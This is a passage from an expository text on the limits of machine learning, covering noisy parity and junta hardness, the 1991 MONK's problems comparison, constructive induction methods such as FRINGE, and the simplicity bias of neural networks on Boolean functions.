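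Some small functions are hard to learn even from uniform data. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of the n attributes. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (Chatterjee, 2026) explains that the number of examples needed grows only with log n for fixed k, but the obvious search, which tries every set of k attributes, takes time of about n^k. With ten relevant attributes among 1,000, about 15,300 examples are enough by the bound for finite hypothesis classes, but there are 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten attributes to check. The fastest known method for uniform data takes about n^(0.6k), which is still not polynomial when k grows with n. One difficult case is the parity of k attributes.

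### Parity with clean and noisy labels

For parity functions of any length, a learner can avoid searching through sets of attributes altogether. Let a1 to an record which attributes the target includes. Each example then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are four attributes and these examples:

| Example | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | a1 = 1 |
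| 1100 | 1 | a1 + a2 = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | a2 + a3 = 1 |
| 0011 | 1 | a3 + a4 = 1 |

The solution is a1 = 1, a2 = 0, a3 = 1 and a4 = 0, so the target is the parity of x1 and x3. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to cancel unknowns, solves such systems in time roughly proportional to n³. A learner that uses a language of parities therefore needs few examples and little time to learn a function that learners using trees, DNF or threshold units fail to learn.

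Random errors in the labels destroy this advantage, because adding equations also adds their errors. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of ten equations is correct only 55% of the time, and the sum of 20 only 50.6%. Elimination on many attributes has to add many equations, so its results soon become useless.

The obstacle is the amount of computation, not the number of examples. If all cases are equally likely, the right parity agrees with about 90% of the noisy labels and every other parity with about half. With 1,000 attributes, about 8,700 examples are enough to identify the right parity with 95% probability, but there are 2^1000 candidates to compare. The best known method, by Avrim Blum and colleagues, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for n attributes, and most researchers believe no polynomial-time method exists. Some researchers now assume the problem is hard and use that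 assumption to prove other results. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) assumes that noisy parities of k attributes require time n^(Ω(k)), where the exponent is at least a constant times k, and derives limits for learning k-juntas. Quantum computers can learn noisy parities quickly from quantum versions of the examples, but Chatterjee attributes this to the more powerful source of examples.

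Random errors are less harmful for most of the other classes. Michael Kearns explained why with a model called statistical-query learning. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. It asks for averages, such as the share of cases in which x3 and the label are both 1, and receives each answer to within a tolerance τ. Random errors change these averages in a predictable way, so a learner can correct for them. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from such queries is also efficiently learnable from randomly mislabelled examples. These classes include conjunctions and threshold units.

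It doesn't cover parity, even when all the labels are correct. The proof for uniform data needs no unproven assumption:

1. The answer to a query is a part that doesn't depend on the target, plus the correlation between the target and some fixed function.
2. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so no fixed function can correlate with many of them. At most 1/(4τ²) parities can change the answer by more than τ.
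3. For all the others, the answer may be the same as for random labels. Each such answer therefore rules out at most 1/(4τ²) targets.

With 100 attributes and a tolerance of 0.001, one query rules out at most 250,000 of the 2^100 parities, so the learner would need about 5 × 10^24 queries. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) developed this kind of argument into a general test for which classes such learners can handle. Polynomial-size decision trees also fail the test, because a tree with n leaves can express the parity of any log2 n attributes, and the number of such parities grows faster than any fixed power of n.

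Greedy tree learners and naive Bayes choose their splits and weights from proportions in the data, so the limit applies to them. Gaussian elimination avoids the limit by using the exact label of each example, so a few wrong labels are enough to make it fail.

Errors that aren't random are harder to handle. Suppose some threshold unit classifies 99% of a data set correctly, and the labels on the other 1% are arbitrary. Servedio reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a threshold unit that classifies even 51% correctly. Linear programming works only if some threshold unit fits every example.

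### Problems that are hard in every language

The colouring argument leaves open whether a different language would help, and for DNF with three terms, one does. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant looked for classes that no polynomial-time learner can learn, even if it can output any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt messages she chooses, and each pair of encrypted and original messages gives her a labelled example of the decryption function. She can collect as many of these examples as she likes. If she could learn the function from them, whatever language her learning algorithm used, she could read other people's messages. So if the encryption is secure, some functions with short descriptions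 cannot be learned efficiently.

Kearns and Valiant also made the hard functions simpler. Decryption in the RSA system requires raising a number to a large power. They added the number's repeated squares to the input, so that decryption only requires multiplying some of them together. Anyone can compute the squares, so learning stays as hard as before, but the target function can now be written as a formula of polynomial size.

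Small trees and short DNF formulas are simpler still, and it took longer to prove anything about them. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, noted that the usual proofs of NP-hardness don't seem to work when the learner may use any language. They used a new assumption about random logical problems to show that DNF formulas are hard to learn, but other researchers soon showed that the assumption was false. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF’s*, replaced it with the more standard assumption that it is hard to prove that random formulas of a certain type have no solution. Their result covers DNF formulas in which the number of terms grows faster than log n. In 2021 Daniely and Gal Vardi extended it to any number of terms that grows with n, under a different assumption.

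The main earlier result on trees and juntas came from Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson in 2010. It covers juntas with about log n relevant attributes, and therefore trees of polynomial size, but depends on two assumptions they introduced. Many researchers still regarded the problem as open under standard assumptions.

### Vardi's result for small trees and juntas

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) gives such a proof, which Vardi developed with the help of AI tools, mainly GPT-6 Astra. The proof rests on learning with errors (LWE), a problem that also underlies much of modern cryptography. LWE resembles noisy parity but uses a modulus larger than 2. If the modulus is 17 and the secret is (3, 5), the random pair (4, 9) gives 4 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 57, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17. A small random error might change this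 to 7. The task is to distinguish a list of such pairs and their noisy results from a list of random numbers.

Vardi uses two versions of the assumption that this is hard for a secret of d numbers. Under the stronger version, no algorithm succeeds in time 2^(o(d)), where the exponent grows more slowly than d. Under the weaker one, no algorithm succeeds in time 2^(O(d^β)), for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1. Other researchers had already used both kinds of assumption.

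The proof starts from an encryption method by Oded Regev, whose public key is a list of LWE samples:

1. To encrypt a bit, add up a random selection of the samples. If the bit is 1, also add half the modulus to the result. Someone who knows the secret can subtract the exact part. What remains is close to 0 if the bit is 0, and close to half the modulus if it is 1.
2. The encrypted messages are examples and the bits are their labels. Decryption is the target function, but at this stage it may depend on every number in the message.
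3. Divide these numbers into blocks. Replace each block with a table that lists its exact result for every possible value of the matching part of the secret. With the modulus 17 and blocks of two numbers, each table has 17² = 289 entries. If that part of the secret is (3, 5), decryption reads only the entry for (3, 5).
4. The positions of these entries are the same in every example, so the target depends on few attributes. Rounding the entries reduces their number further.
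5. Run the junta learner on these examples and test whether it can predict the bit in a new message. If the public key consists of real LWE samples, it can. If the key is random, the message contains almost no information about the bit, and the prediction is right only about half the time. The learner therefore distinguishes the two, which contradicts the assumption.

Larger blocks mean fewer relevant attributes but much larger tables, so the result depends on the running time of the LWE attacks that the assumption rules out. The next table shows the number of relevant attributes, k, that is enough to rule out a polynomial-time learner, ignoring constant factors. The same limits apply to decision trees with at most 2^k leaves.

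| No algorithm solves LWE in time | Learning is not polynomial once k reaches |
|---|---|
| 2^(O(d^(2/3))) | (log n)^(1/2) × (log log n)² |
| 2^(O(d^(3/4))) | (log n)^(1/3) × (log log n)² |
| 2^(o(d)) | anything that grows faster than log log n × log log log n |

In every row, k can grow more slowly than log n, so the trees can have fewer leaves than any fixed power of n. The functions also have short DNF formulas, with at most 2^k terms, each with at most k literals. Vardi believes this is the first proof from LWE that polynomial-size DNF formulas are hard to learn in any language.

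This lower bound also nearly matches the running time of the known algorithms. For trees with n leaves, the method of Ehrenfeucht and Haussler takes time n^(O(log n)). Under the stronger assumption, Vardi rules out any learner whose exponent grows more slowly than log n/(log log n)², so a better algorithm could reduce the exponent by a factor of about (log log n)² at most. These bounds describe growth as n increases, and they don't exclude a fast program for a problem of a given size. For a million attributes, log n is 20 and (log log n)² is about 19, so their ratio is only about 1.

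Vardi asks whether the proof can be extended to juntas with about log log n relevant attributes, or with any number that grows with n. The gap in the exponent has not been closed. It is also unknown whether small trees and juntas are also hard to learn from uniform data. Vardi's construction can't settle this, because all the entries in a table come from the same few numbers and are far from independent.

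## The MONK's problems: measured gaps and how new features close them

A 1991 comparison measured how far working programs can differ on a small problem that is easy in one language and awkward in another. It took place at a summer school on machine learning in a Belgian priory, so its three test problems became known as the MONK's problems. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* page, it was the first international comparison of learning algorithms. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes the problems and the results of nearly 20 programs.

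### Three rules about robots

The examples are imaginary robots with six attributes:

| Attribute | Values, in order |
|---|---|
| Head shape | round, square, octagon |
| Body shape | round, square, octagon |
| Smiling | yes, no |
| Holding | sword, balloon, flag |
| Jacket colour | red, yellow, green, blue |
| Tie | yes, no |

This allows 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 robots. Each problem has its own target function:

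- Problem 1: the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red. This is true of 216 robots. The programs received 124 training examples.
- Problem 2: exactly two of the six attributes have their first value. This is true of 142 robots, and there were 169 training examples.
- Problem 3: the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not an octagon. This is true of 228 robots. There were 122 training examples, six of them with the wrong label.

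The test for each problem used all 432 robots, including those in the training set. The table gives some of the scores that Thrun (1991), in *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*, announced to other researchers:

| Program | Type | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 | tree | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| ID3, no windowing | tree | 83.2% | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| TDIDT (another version of ID3) | tree | 75.7% | 66.7% | not run |
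| Assistant Professional | tree, two branches per test | 100% | 81.3% | 100% |
| CN2 | rules | 100% | 69.0% | 89.1% |
| AQR | rules | 95.9% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| mFOIL | rules | 100% | 69.2% | 100% |
| AQ17-FCLS | rules with thresholds | not given | 92.6% | 97.2% |
| AQ17-HCI | rules with new attributes | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
| AQ17-DCI | rules with new attributes | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Backpropagation | neural network | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
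| Backpropagation, weight decay | neural network | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Cascade correlation | neural network | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Always the more common label | | 50.0% | 67.1% | 52.8% |

(Windowing means growing a tree from part of the training data, then adding examples that it gets wrong and growing it again. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.)

### Why trees and rules failed on problem 2

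On problem 2, ID3 and CN2 were barely more accurate than a program that answers "no" for every robot, which is right for 290 of the 432. Even this comparison overstates their performance, because the test included the 169 training examples. A program that memorized those and answered "no" for all other robots would have scored 81.9%. None of the tree learners reached that figure, and neither did CN2, AQR or mFOIL.

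The target function has no short description in their languages. If exactly two of a robot's attributes have their first value, changing any attribute to or from its first value changes the label. An exact DNF term must therefore mention all six attributes. If the terms can test whether an attribute has its first value, the formula needs 15 terms, one for each pair of attributes. The term for "smiling and wearing a tie" covers 24 robots, but some of the others cover only four. A CNF formula is no better, since it needs 26 clauses.

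ID3 has a further handicap because its tests have one branch for each value of an attribute. In problem 2, changing a robot's jacket from yellow to green never changes its label, but a test on jacket colour separates the two robots. Each positive leaf of an exact tree can then hold only one robot, so the tree needs 142 positive leaves. The 64 positive training examples give such a tree no information about the other 78 positive robots.

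Assistant Professional splits an attribute's values into two groups at each test, so a single test can separate red jackets from all others. With such tests, the smallest exact tree has 41 leaves. The program built one with 57 leaves and scored 81.3%, about 15 percentage points more than TDIDT, whose tree had 95 leaves. Some of the gain may come from its other refinements, such as better estimates of probabilities from small samples. But even the 41-leaf tree would have only about four training examples per leaf, and the program still did no better than memorization. Its developers found the rule themselves by studying the test data.

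Sašo Džeroski, who wrote mFOIL, blamed its poor result on the small number of examples for each term and on the program's preference for short rules, which always misclassify some cases in this problem.

### Counting instead of listing

The label depends only on how many attributes have their first value:

| Attributes with their first value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
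| Robots | 24 | 92 | 142 | 113 | 49 | 11 | 1 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A language that can express counts needs only two thresholds: the count is at least two, and not at least three. A single linear threshold unit can't express this, because the label changes from 0 to 1 and back as the count rises. Two units can compute the thresholds, and a third can combine their outputs. Neural networks are built by connecting similar units, and all three network entries scored 100%.

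The form of the inputs also matters. The usual coding for attributes like these gives a network one input for each value, 17 in all, and sets an input to 1 if the robot has that value. Six of these inputs mark the values to be counted, so equal weights on them give the count. If jacket colour were a single number from 1 to 4, the network would need additional units to recognize red before it could count anything. Part of a network's advantage on this problem can therefore come from how a person chose to code the data.

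The finite bound shows roughly how much a counting language helps. Suppose a rule picks at most one value of each attribute and labels a robot 1 if the number of those values the robot has lies between two limits. There are at most 80,640 such rules. With δ = 0.05, such a rule that fits 169 examples has an error of at most 8.5%. For a DNF formula with 15 terms, the bound is 44%, even if the learner already knows that only first values matter.

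AQ17-FCLS shows what happens when a language can count but lacks something else. Its rules list several conditions and apply when a given share of them are true. It described the robots with the label 0 in two rules:

- at least three of the six attributes have their first value
- at least five of the six attributes do not have their first value

Together these rules are exactly right. But the program also had to write rules for label 1, and it had no way to express "neither of the above". Instead it wrote 18 rules, most covering five training examples or fewer. When a robot matched the rules for both labels equally well, the program sometimes chose the wrong label. It scored 92.6%. Its developers planned to add negation to the next version.

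### Problems 1 and 3

Problem 1 has a short DNF formula, and most of the rule learners solved it. A language that can test only one attribute at a time needs three terms to express that the head and body have the same shape, one for each shape. mFOIL can compare two attributes directly, so its solution had two lines, one for equal shapes and one for red jackets.

Results for trees varied much more. TDIDT's tree first tested the jacket colour and correctly labelled every robot with a red jacket 1. In the branch for blue jackets, it then correctly compared the head and body shapes. But in the branch for yellow jackets it next tested what the robot was holding, and in the branch for green jackets whether it wore a tie, and neither affects the label. This is the replication problem again, because TDIDT had to learn the comparison of shapes three times, each time from only about 30 examples. Assistant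 Professional could keep all the jackets that were not red in one branch. Its tree had eight leaves and made no mistakes.

On problem 3, some of the rule and tree learners did better than the networks. The target function has two short terms, and five programs found it exactly despite the six wrong labels. The best networks scored 97.2%, with 12 mistakes. The term for green jackets and swords adds only 12 robots, all with octagonal bodies, to those the other term covers. AQ17-FCLS found only the other term and also scored 97.2%.

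A training set of this size contains about three of those 12 robots on average, and this one also contained six errors, so a learner that ignores small groups of unusual examples will tend to ignore the real exception along with the errors. AQ14-NT, which scored 100%, removed errors in stages. It learned a set of rules, dropped those that covered few examples, deleted the examples that no remaining rule covered, and started again. After two rounds it still had the rule for green jackets and swords. That rule covers 36 robots, so it has more support than the 12 exceptions alone would give it.

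Backpropagation had the opposite difficulty. It scored 93.1% on problem 3 without weight decay and 97.2% with it. Weight decay doesn't change which functions the network can express, so the improvement comes from a change in preference bias. CN2 scored only 89.1% on problem 3, although Clark and Niblett designed it for data with errors.

### How much the scores can support

Each score comes from a single training set, and one percentage point is about four of the 432 robots in the domain. The three versions of ID3 scored between 75.7% and 98.6% on problem 1, so any comparison of ID3 with another program there depends heavily on the implementation. But on problem 2, the same three versions scored within 2.4 points of each other and more than 30 points below the networks. That gap is too large and too consistent to come from differences in implementation, and the length of the rule in each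 language explains it.

Thrun and colleagues are only partly right that their results are less biased than usual because each researcher was an advocate of the method being tested. A group in Karlsruhe ran ID3 and CN2 from its own library of standard algorithms, which it had built to find out what such methods could do for robotics. The AQ group at George Mason University wrote several programs and reported only those it considered suitable for each problem. For AQ17-FCLS on problem 3, it used the error tolerance that gave the best results of those it had tried.

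People also chose the target functions to make particular points. Problem 2 was meant to be difficult for DNF and CNF, so it can show that such a gap exists but not how often one occurs in practice. Later collections relied more on real data. *Proben1* (Prechelt, 1994) contains 15 data sets for testing neural networks, all but one of them real.

### A program that invented the count

AQ17-DCI solved problem 2 by adding an attribute to its language. Building new attributes from the old ones during learning is called constructive induction. The program does it in several ways:

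1. It combines pairs of attributes by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or comparing them.
2. It calculates properties of the whole example, such as the largest value, the most frequent value, or the number of attributes that have a given value.
3. It looks for groups of Boolean attributes that play interchangeable roles, and adds up the attributes in each group.
4. It scores each new attribute by how well it separates the labels, and keeps those that score high enough.

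On problem 2, the program found that the number of attributes with the value 1 separated the labels well. It then needed only three rules, each with one condition: the label is 1 if the number is two, 0 if it is less than two, and 0 if it is more than two. On problem 1, it constructed the comparison of head and body shape in the same way. Both sets of rules were exactly right.

The program succeeded partly because its default list of functions already included counting equal values. Its success also depended on how people had numbered the values. "Round", "yes", "sword" and "red" were all number 1, so counting the 1s gave the right answer. If someone had listed the jacket colours with blue first and red last, the robots and the target function would be the same, but the count of 1s would include blue jackets instead of red ones. The change would not affect ID3 or a network with one input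 per value.

AQ17-HCI instead built new attributes from its own rules. It learned a first set of rules, joined the best ones for each label with OR to make a new attribute, and learned again with that attribute added to its language. It used only logical operations, and on problem 2 it built dozens of intermediate attributes, some defined in terms of others. Its final ten rules scored 93.1%, far better than CN2's result and well above memorization, but "exactly two" is hard to recognize in them.

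### FRINGE

New attributes can also remove the replication problem in decision trees. A learner could add every AND of up to three literals in advance, but nearly all of them would be useless. Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, presented a program called FRINGE that looks for useful ones in a tree it has already grown:

1. Grow a decision tree with the current attributes.
2. For each positive leaf at least two tests below the root, take the last two tests on its path. Their AND becomes a new attribute, with a negation for any test that the path fails.
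3. Add the new attributes to the description of every example.
4. Grow a new tree, and repeat until no new attributes appear or their number reaches a limit.

The name refers to the outer edge of the tree, where the program looks. If the training data are all 32 cases of x1x2 OR x3x4x5, it proceeds as follows:

| Round | Tests in the tree | Leaves | Useful new attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 and x2, then x3, x4 and x5 in two places | 9 | x1x2 and x4x5 |
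| 2 | x1x2, then x4x5, then x3 | 4 | x3x4x5 |
| 3 | x1x2, then x3x4x5 | 3 | none |

In the first round, two of the three positive leaves produce the same attribute, x4x5, because the tree contains two copies of those tests. The second tree has no replication. It tests x4x5 and then x3 on the way to a positive leaf, which gives the complete term. Each round can double the length of the longest AND, so a term of eight literals takes at least three rounds.

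FRINGE can also use a new attribute in negated form. Since AND and NOT are enough to build any Boolean function, FRINGE could construct any of them. The trees it grows determine which ones it constructs first.

Pagallo tested the program on random DNF formulas and several other functions, usually with irrelevant attributes added. For each function she made ten runs, drawing all examples with equal probability. The number of training examples was roughly the number of bits needed to write the target function, divided by an intended error of 10%. The program used two thirds of these examples to grow its trees and one third to prune them, and she measured the error on 2,000 new examples.

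With 1,980 or more examples, FRINGE exactly recovered one of the random formulas, which had ten terms. The final tree had ten tests, each a term of the formula. FRINGE also recovered an 11-attribute multiplexer, in which three attributes determine which of the other eight gives the label. For some of the random formulas, it left out one or two terms that were much longer than the rest, but this hardly affected its accuracy because such long terms are seldom true.

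To test whether arbitrary new attributes would also help, Pagallo ran a version that joined randomly chosen pairs. It added as many attributes per round as FRINGE did, but its error and tree size hardly changed. FRINGE's improvement therefore came from choosing the right attributes rather than from simply enlarging the language.

FRINGE did poorly on the majority function of 11 attributes, as ordinary trees did. That function has 462 terms in its shortest DNF formula, and no small set of ANDs makes it much simpler. FRINGE would probably have had similar trouble with problem 2, where the useful new attribute is a count. It learned parity exactly with four relevant attributes but not with five. Greedy trees for parity consist mostly of tests chosen by chance, so the tests near their leaves, which FRINGE combines into new attributes, are rarely useful.

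Errors in the attributes harmed both FRINGE and the ordinary tree learner more than errors in the labels did. On real data, FRINGE had less room to improve accuracy because the ordinary trees already had error rates below 0.78% on mushroom and thyroid disease records. FRINGE was at least as accurate on these records and produced smaller trees.

### The choice of new attributes is also a bias

The idea of a learner that extends its own language goes back to Utgoff and Mitchell, whose 1982 paper proposed three steps. The program detects that no hypothesis in its language fits the examples, collects suggestions for new terms, and then works out how the chosen term relates to the existing ones. In this part of their paper, a term is a word in the language, such as "integer", not an AND of literals.

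Their example, which they worked out by hand, comes from a program that learns when to use a certain method for solving integrals. The method works for cos⁵x and cos⁷x but not for cos⁶x. The program's language has terms for particular exponents, for all integers and for all real numbers, and none of these includes 5 and 7 while excluding 6. At least three extensions would repair this:

| New term for the exponent | Prediction for cos⁸x | Prediction for cos⁹x |
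|---|---|---|
| 5 or 7 | fails | fails |
| Any integer except 6 | works | works |
| Any odd integer | fails | works |

All three fit the examples equally well but lead to different predictions, so choosing among them requires a bias, just as choosing among hypotheses does. A program can produce the first two by combining terms it already has. To reach the third, Utgoff and Mitchell reason backwards through the solution of a positive example. The solution rewrites cos⁷x as (cos²x)³ cos x, replaces cos²x with 1 − sin²x, and substitutes u for sin x, which leaves a polynomial that is easy to integrate. This works only if removing one cosine leaves an even power, so the exponent has to be odd.

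The third extension is the right one, and the program would get it from knowledge of integration rather than from more examples. Utgoff and Mitchell expected such analysis to be too difficult to use alone and planned to combine it with learning from examples.

Without some limit or order of preference, adding attributes would bring back the problem of the unbiased learner. In problem 2, the training set covers 169 of the 432 robots, so 2^263 functions fit it, one for each way of labeling the other 263. If a program could add any function as an attribute, each of these could be written as a tree with a single test, and a preference for small trees would no longer distinguish between them. FRINGE avoids this by building only ANDs of tests that occur together in its trees, and AQ17-DCI by using a short list of operations. These choices suit different functions, which is why AQ17-DCI could solve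 problem 2 and FRINGE failed on majority.

New attributes also increase the number of examples that the bounds require. With 20 attributes, there are 760 ANDs of two literals on different attributes. Naming one of them takes about ten bits, compared with five for an original attribute. By the code-length bound at ε = 0.05, the five extra bits add about 70 examples for each test. The program may add only a few of the 760, but it chooses them after looking at the training data, so the bound has to allow for every one it might have chosen. For the ten-pair function, the extra examples for ten tests are still far fewer than the number needed to learn a tree with 2,047 leaves.

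Errors in the data make it harder to decide when to extend the language. Utgoff and Mitchell assume that every label is correct and extend the language when no hypothesis fits the data. A single wrong label can also leave no hypothesis that fits, and lead the program to add a term that describes only the error. Even without such errors, Utgoff and Mitchell expected many suggested terms to be wrong, and they wanted programs to add new terms provisionally and remove any that proved useless.

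## Neural networks

A neural network learns its own intermediate attributes during training. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit in a hidden layer (one between the inputs and the output) computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent.

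With enough units, a network can express every Boolean function of its attributes. For x1x2 OR x3x4, two hidden units can compute max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x3 + x4 − 1), and the label is 1 if their sum is above 0. A network can compute any DNF formula the same way, with one hidden unit per term. For any function of n attributes, either the function or its negation has a DNF formula with at most 2^(n−1) terms, so 64 hidden units are enough for any function of seven attributes. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) proves that a number of units proportional to 2^n is enough for any function of n attributes, and cites a lower bound for logic circuits as evidence that this is nearly the best possible.

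A large network therefore has a preference bias rather than a restriction bias. If it trains on 64 of the 128 possible cases of seven binary attributes, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data. The one it learns depends on how many weight settings compute each function and which settings gradient descent reaches.

### A small network that training may not find

Parity needs 524,288 terms in DNF with 20 attributes, but a network can compute it with 20 hidden units. Let s be the number of attributes that are 1. The hidden units compute max(0, s), max(0, s − 1), max(0, s − 2) and so on. The output adds them with weights 1, −2, 2, −2, ... For four attributes:

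| s | max(0, s) | max(0, s − 1) | max(0, s − 2) | max(0, s − 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0 |

At two bits per weight and six per threshold, the network for 20 attributes takes 966 bits to describe. The code-length bound then puts the number of examples needed at about 13,500, compared with 116 million for a decision tree. The figure for the network assumes that the learning program can find such a network.

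Gradient descent computes each change to a weight as an average over examples, so it has the same limits on parity as statistical-query learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent can't learn all functions of ReLU networks with width proportional to n in polynomially many steps, because these functions include the parities. The theorem is about the hardest targets, and most others may still be easy to learn. It also covers only gradient descent on the full data, whereas most programs compute each step from a small random batch.

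Gradient descent can learn the parity of a few attributes among many, but the number of training steps needed rises quickly with the number of relevant attributes. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks of limited size need at least about n^(k−1) steps, each with new examples, to learn the parity of k out of n attributes. For 100 attributes, that is 10,000 steps if three are relevant and 10^18 if ten are. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), performance stays flat for a long time while gradient descent gradually amplifies the relevant attributes.

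Gradient descent can learn some other functions in steps. In x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, where attributes take the values 1 and −1, each term after the first multiplies the previous term by one new attribute, so a network can learn x1 first and build on it. Parity doesn't allow this because it is a single long product with no shorter ones leading up to it. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites results by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that a "staircase" like the one in this example is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for gradient descent to learn functions of a few attributes with a two-layer network. This condition is much like the one for greedy decision trees, although the two methods search in very different ways.

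### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

One can see which functions take up most of the space of weights by choosing the weights at random and recording what the network computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this up to ten billion times for a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. This network can express almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10^−39, and even ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats.

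A few functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the function ranked r was close to 1/(r ln 2^128), so the most common one would appear in about 1% of draws. If the formula holds for all the functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 labels and measured its complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. Every function with high probability had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for it. When they trained the network, its error on new cases increased with the complexity of the target function, and it failed to generalize when the target was complex.

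These probabilities can replace code lengths in the bound on error. A function with probability P counts as −log2 P bits, so a probability of one in a million counts as 20 bits. If such a function fits 64 independent examples, the bound on its error is 26% at δ = 0.05. A function of average probability counts as 128 bits, and its bound is above 100%, so it is useless.

The bound doesn't explain why training would end at a probable function. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks more or less at random among the weight settings that fit the examples. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with seven attributes and found that the probabilities from random weights accurately predicted which functions trained networks would compute.

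They also changed the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture the same. Their network had ten layers of 40 units that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. With larger random weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and complex functions become more common. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weight scale of 1 did well on simple targets, and those with a scale of 8 did much worse. An unbiased learner, which picked any function that fit, did no better than chance. All of them did poorly on very complex targets.

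The networks with large weights were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With a weight scale of 1, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions grows, so a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. With a scale of 8, the probability falls more slowly, and nearly all random networks compute complex functions.

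This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers varied the bias and the errors changed as predicted. But training also starts from these weights, so their scale may affect the search as well as the preference.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 cases and discarded every hypothesis above a complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the unbiased learner's error but made little difference to the network with a weight scale of 1. For Boolean functions, this supports Wilson's argument that a strong enough preference makes restricting the hypotheses unnecessary.

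### Networks that are DNF formulas

Lempel-Ziv complexity has no direct connection to a network's weights. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) therefore studied a two-layer network whose weights correspond exactly to DNF formulas, in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*. Each hidden unit represents one term of the formula. The weight from an attribute to that unit is 1 if the term requires the attribute to be 1, −1 if it requires the attribute to be 0, and 0 if it ignores the attribute. These weights determine all the others, except for a switch that negates the whole formula. The number of nonzero weights in the first layer equals the number of literals in the formula.

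Mingard (2025) reports in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that, with four attributes, 100 million random weight settings produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. The constant functions were the most common. The training experiments used seven attributes and sampled weight settings in proportion to how well they fit the examples. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four attributes, whose shortest DNF formulas have at most 32 literals, but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven, which need 192 and 448 literals.

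In this network, weight decay, the penalty on large weights, counts literals, so it directly favors shorter formulas. With this penalty, the program found the shortest formula for the parity of four attributes, with one hidden unit for each of its eight terms. The penalty did not help with parities of more than four attributes.

More training data made the predictions worse on the parity of all seven attributes. A preference for short terms can explain this. Two cases are neighbors if they differ in a single attribute. A term that covers a positive case and its neighbor is one literal shorter than a term that covers only the positive case, so if the neighbor is missing from the training data, the program tends to label it 1 as well. This label is wrong, because neighbors always have opposite labels in parity. A larger training set contains more of each unseen case's neighbors, which makes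 the wrong prediction more likely.

This exact correspondence holds only for a network with discrete weights, and the sampling method is too slow when there are many attributes. A greedier method, closer to gradient descent, gave similar results.

In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) studied gradient descent itself, on a restricted type of network with continuous weights. The networks were trained to learn DNF formulas in which no attribute occurs more than once, such as disjoint pairs, with all cases equally likely. In their experiments, gradient descent reached compact networks whose hidden units matched the formula's terms, even though many networks that don't resemble the formula, such as those that memorize each training example, also fit the examples perfectly.

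The proof uses an earlier result that connects gradient descent with very small steps to a search for the smallest weights that fit the examples. Networks that memorize the examples don't meet the conditions for a solution to this problem, so training can't converge to them. The best solutions correspond exactly to networks whose units match the terms. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds one of these solutions, but the experiments provide evidence that it does. A similar result is unlikely for arbitrary distributions of cases, because these formulas are then as hard to learn as DNF in general.

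### Simple by which measure?

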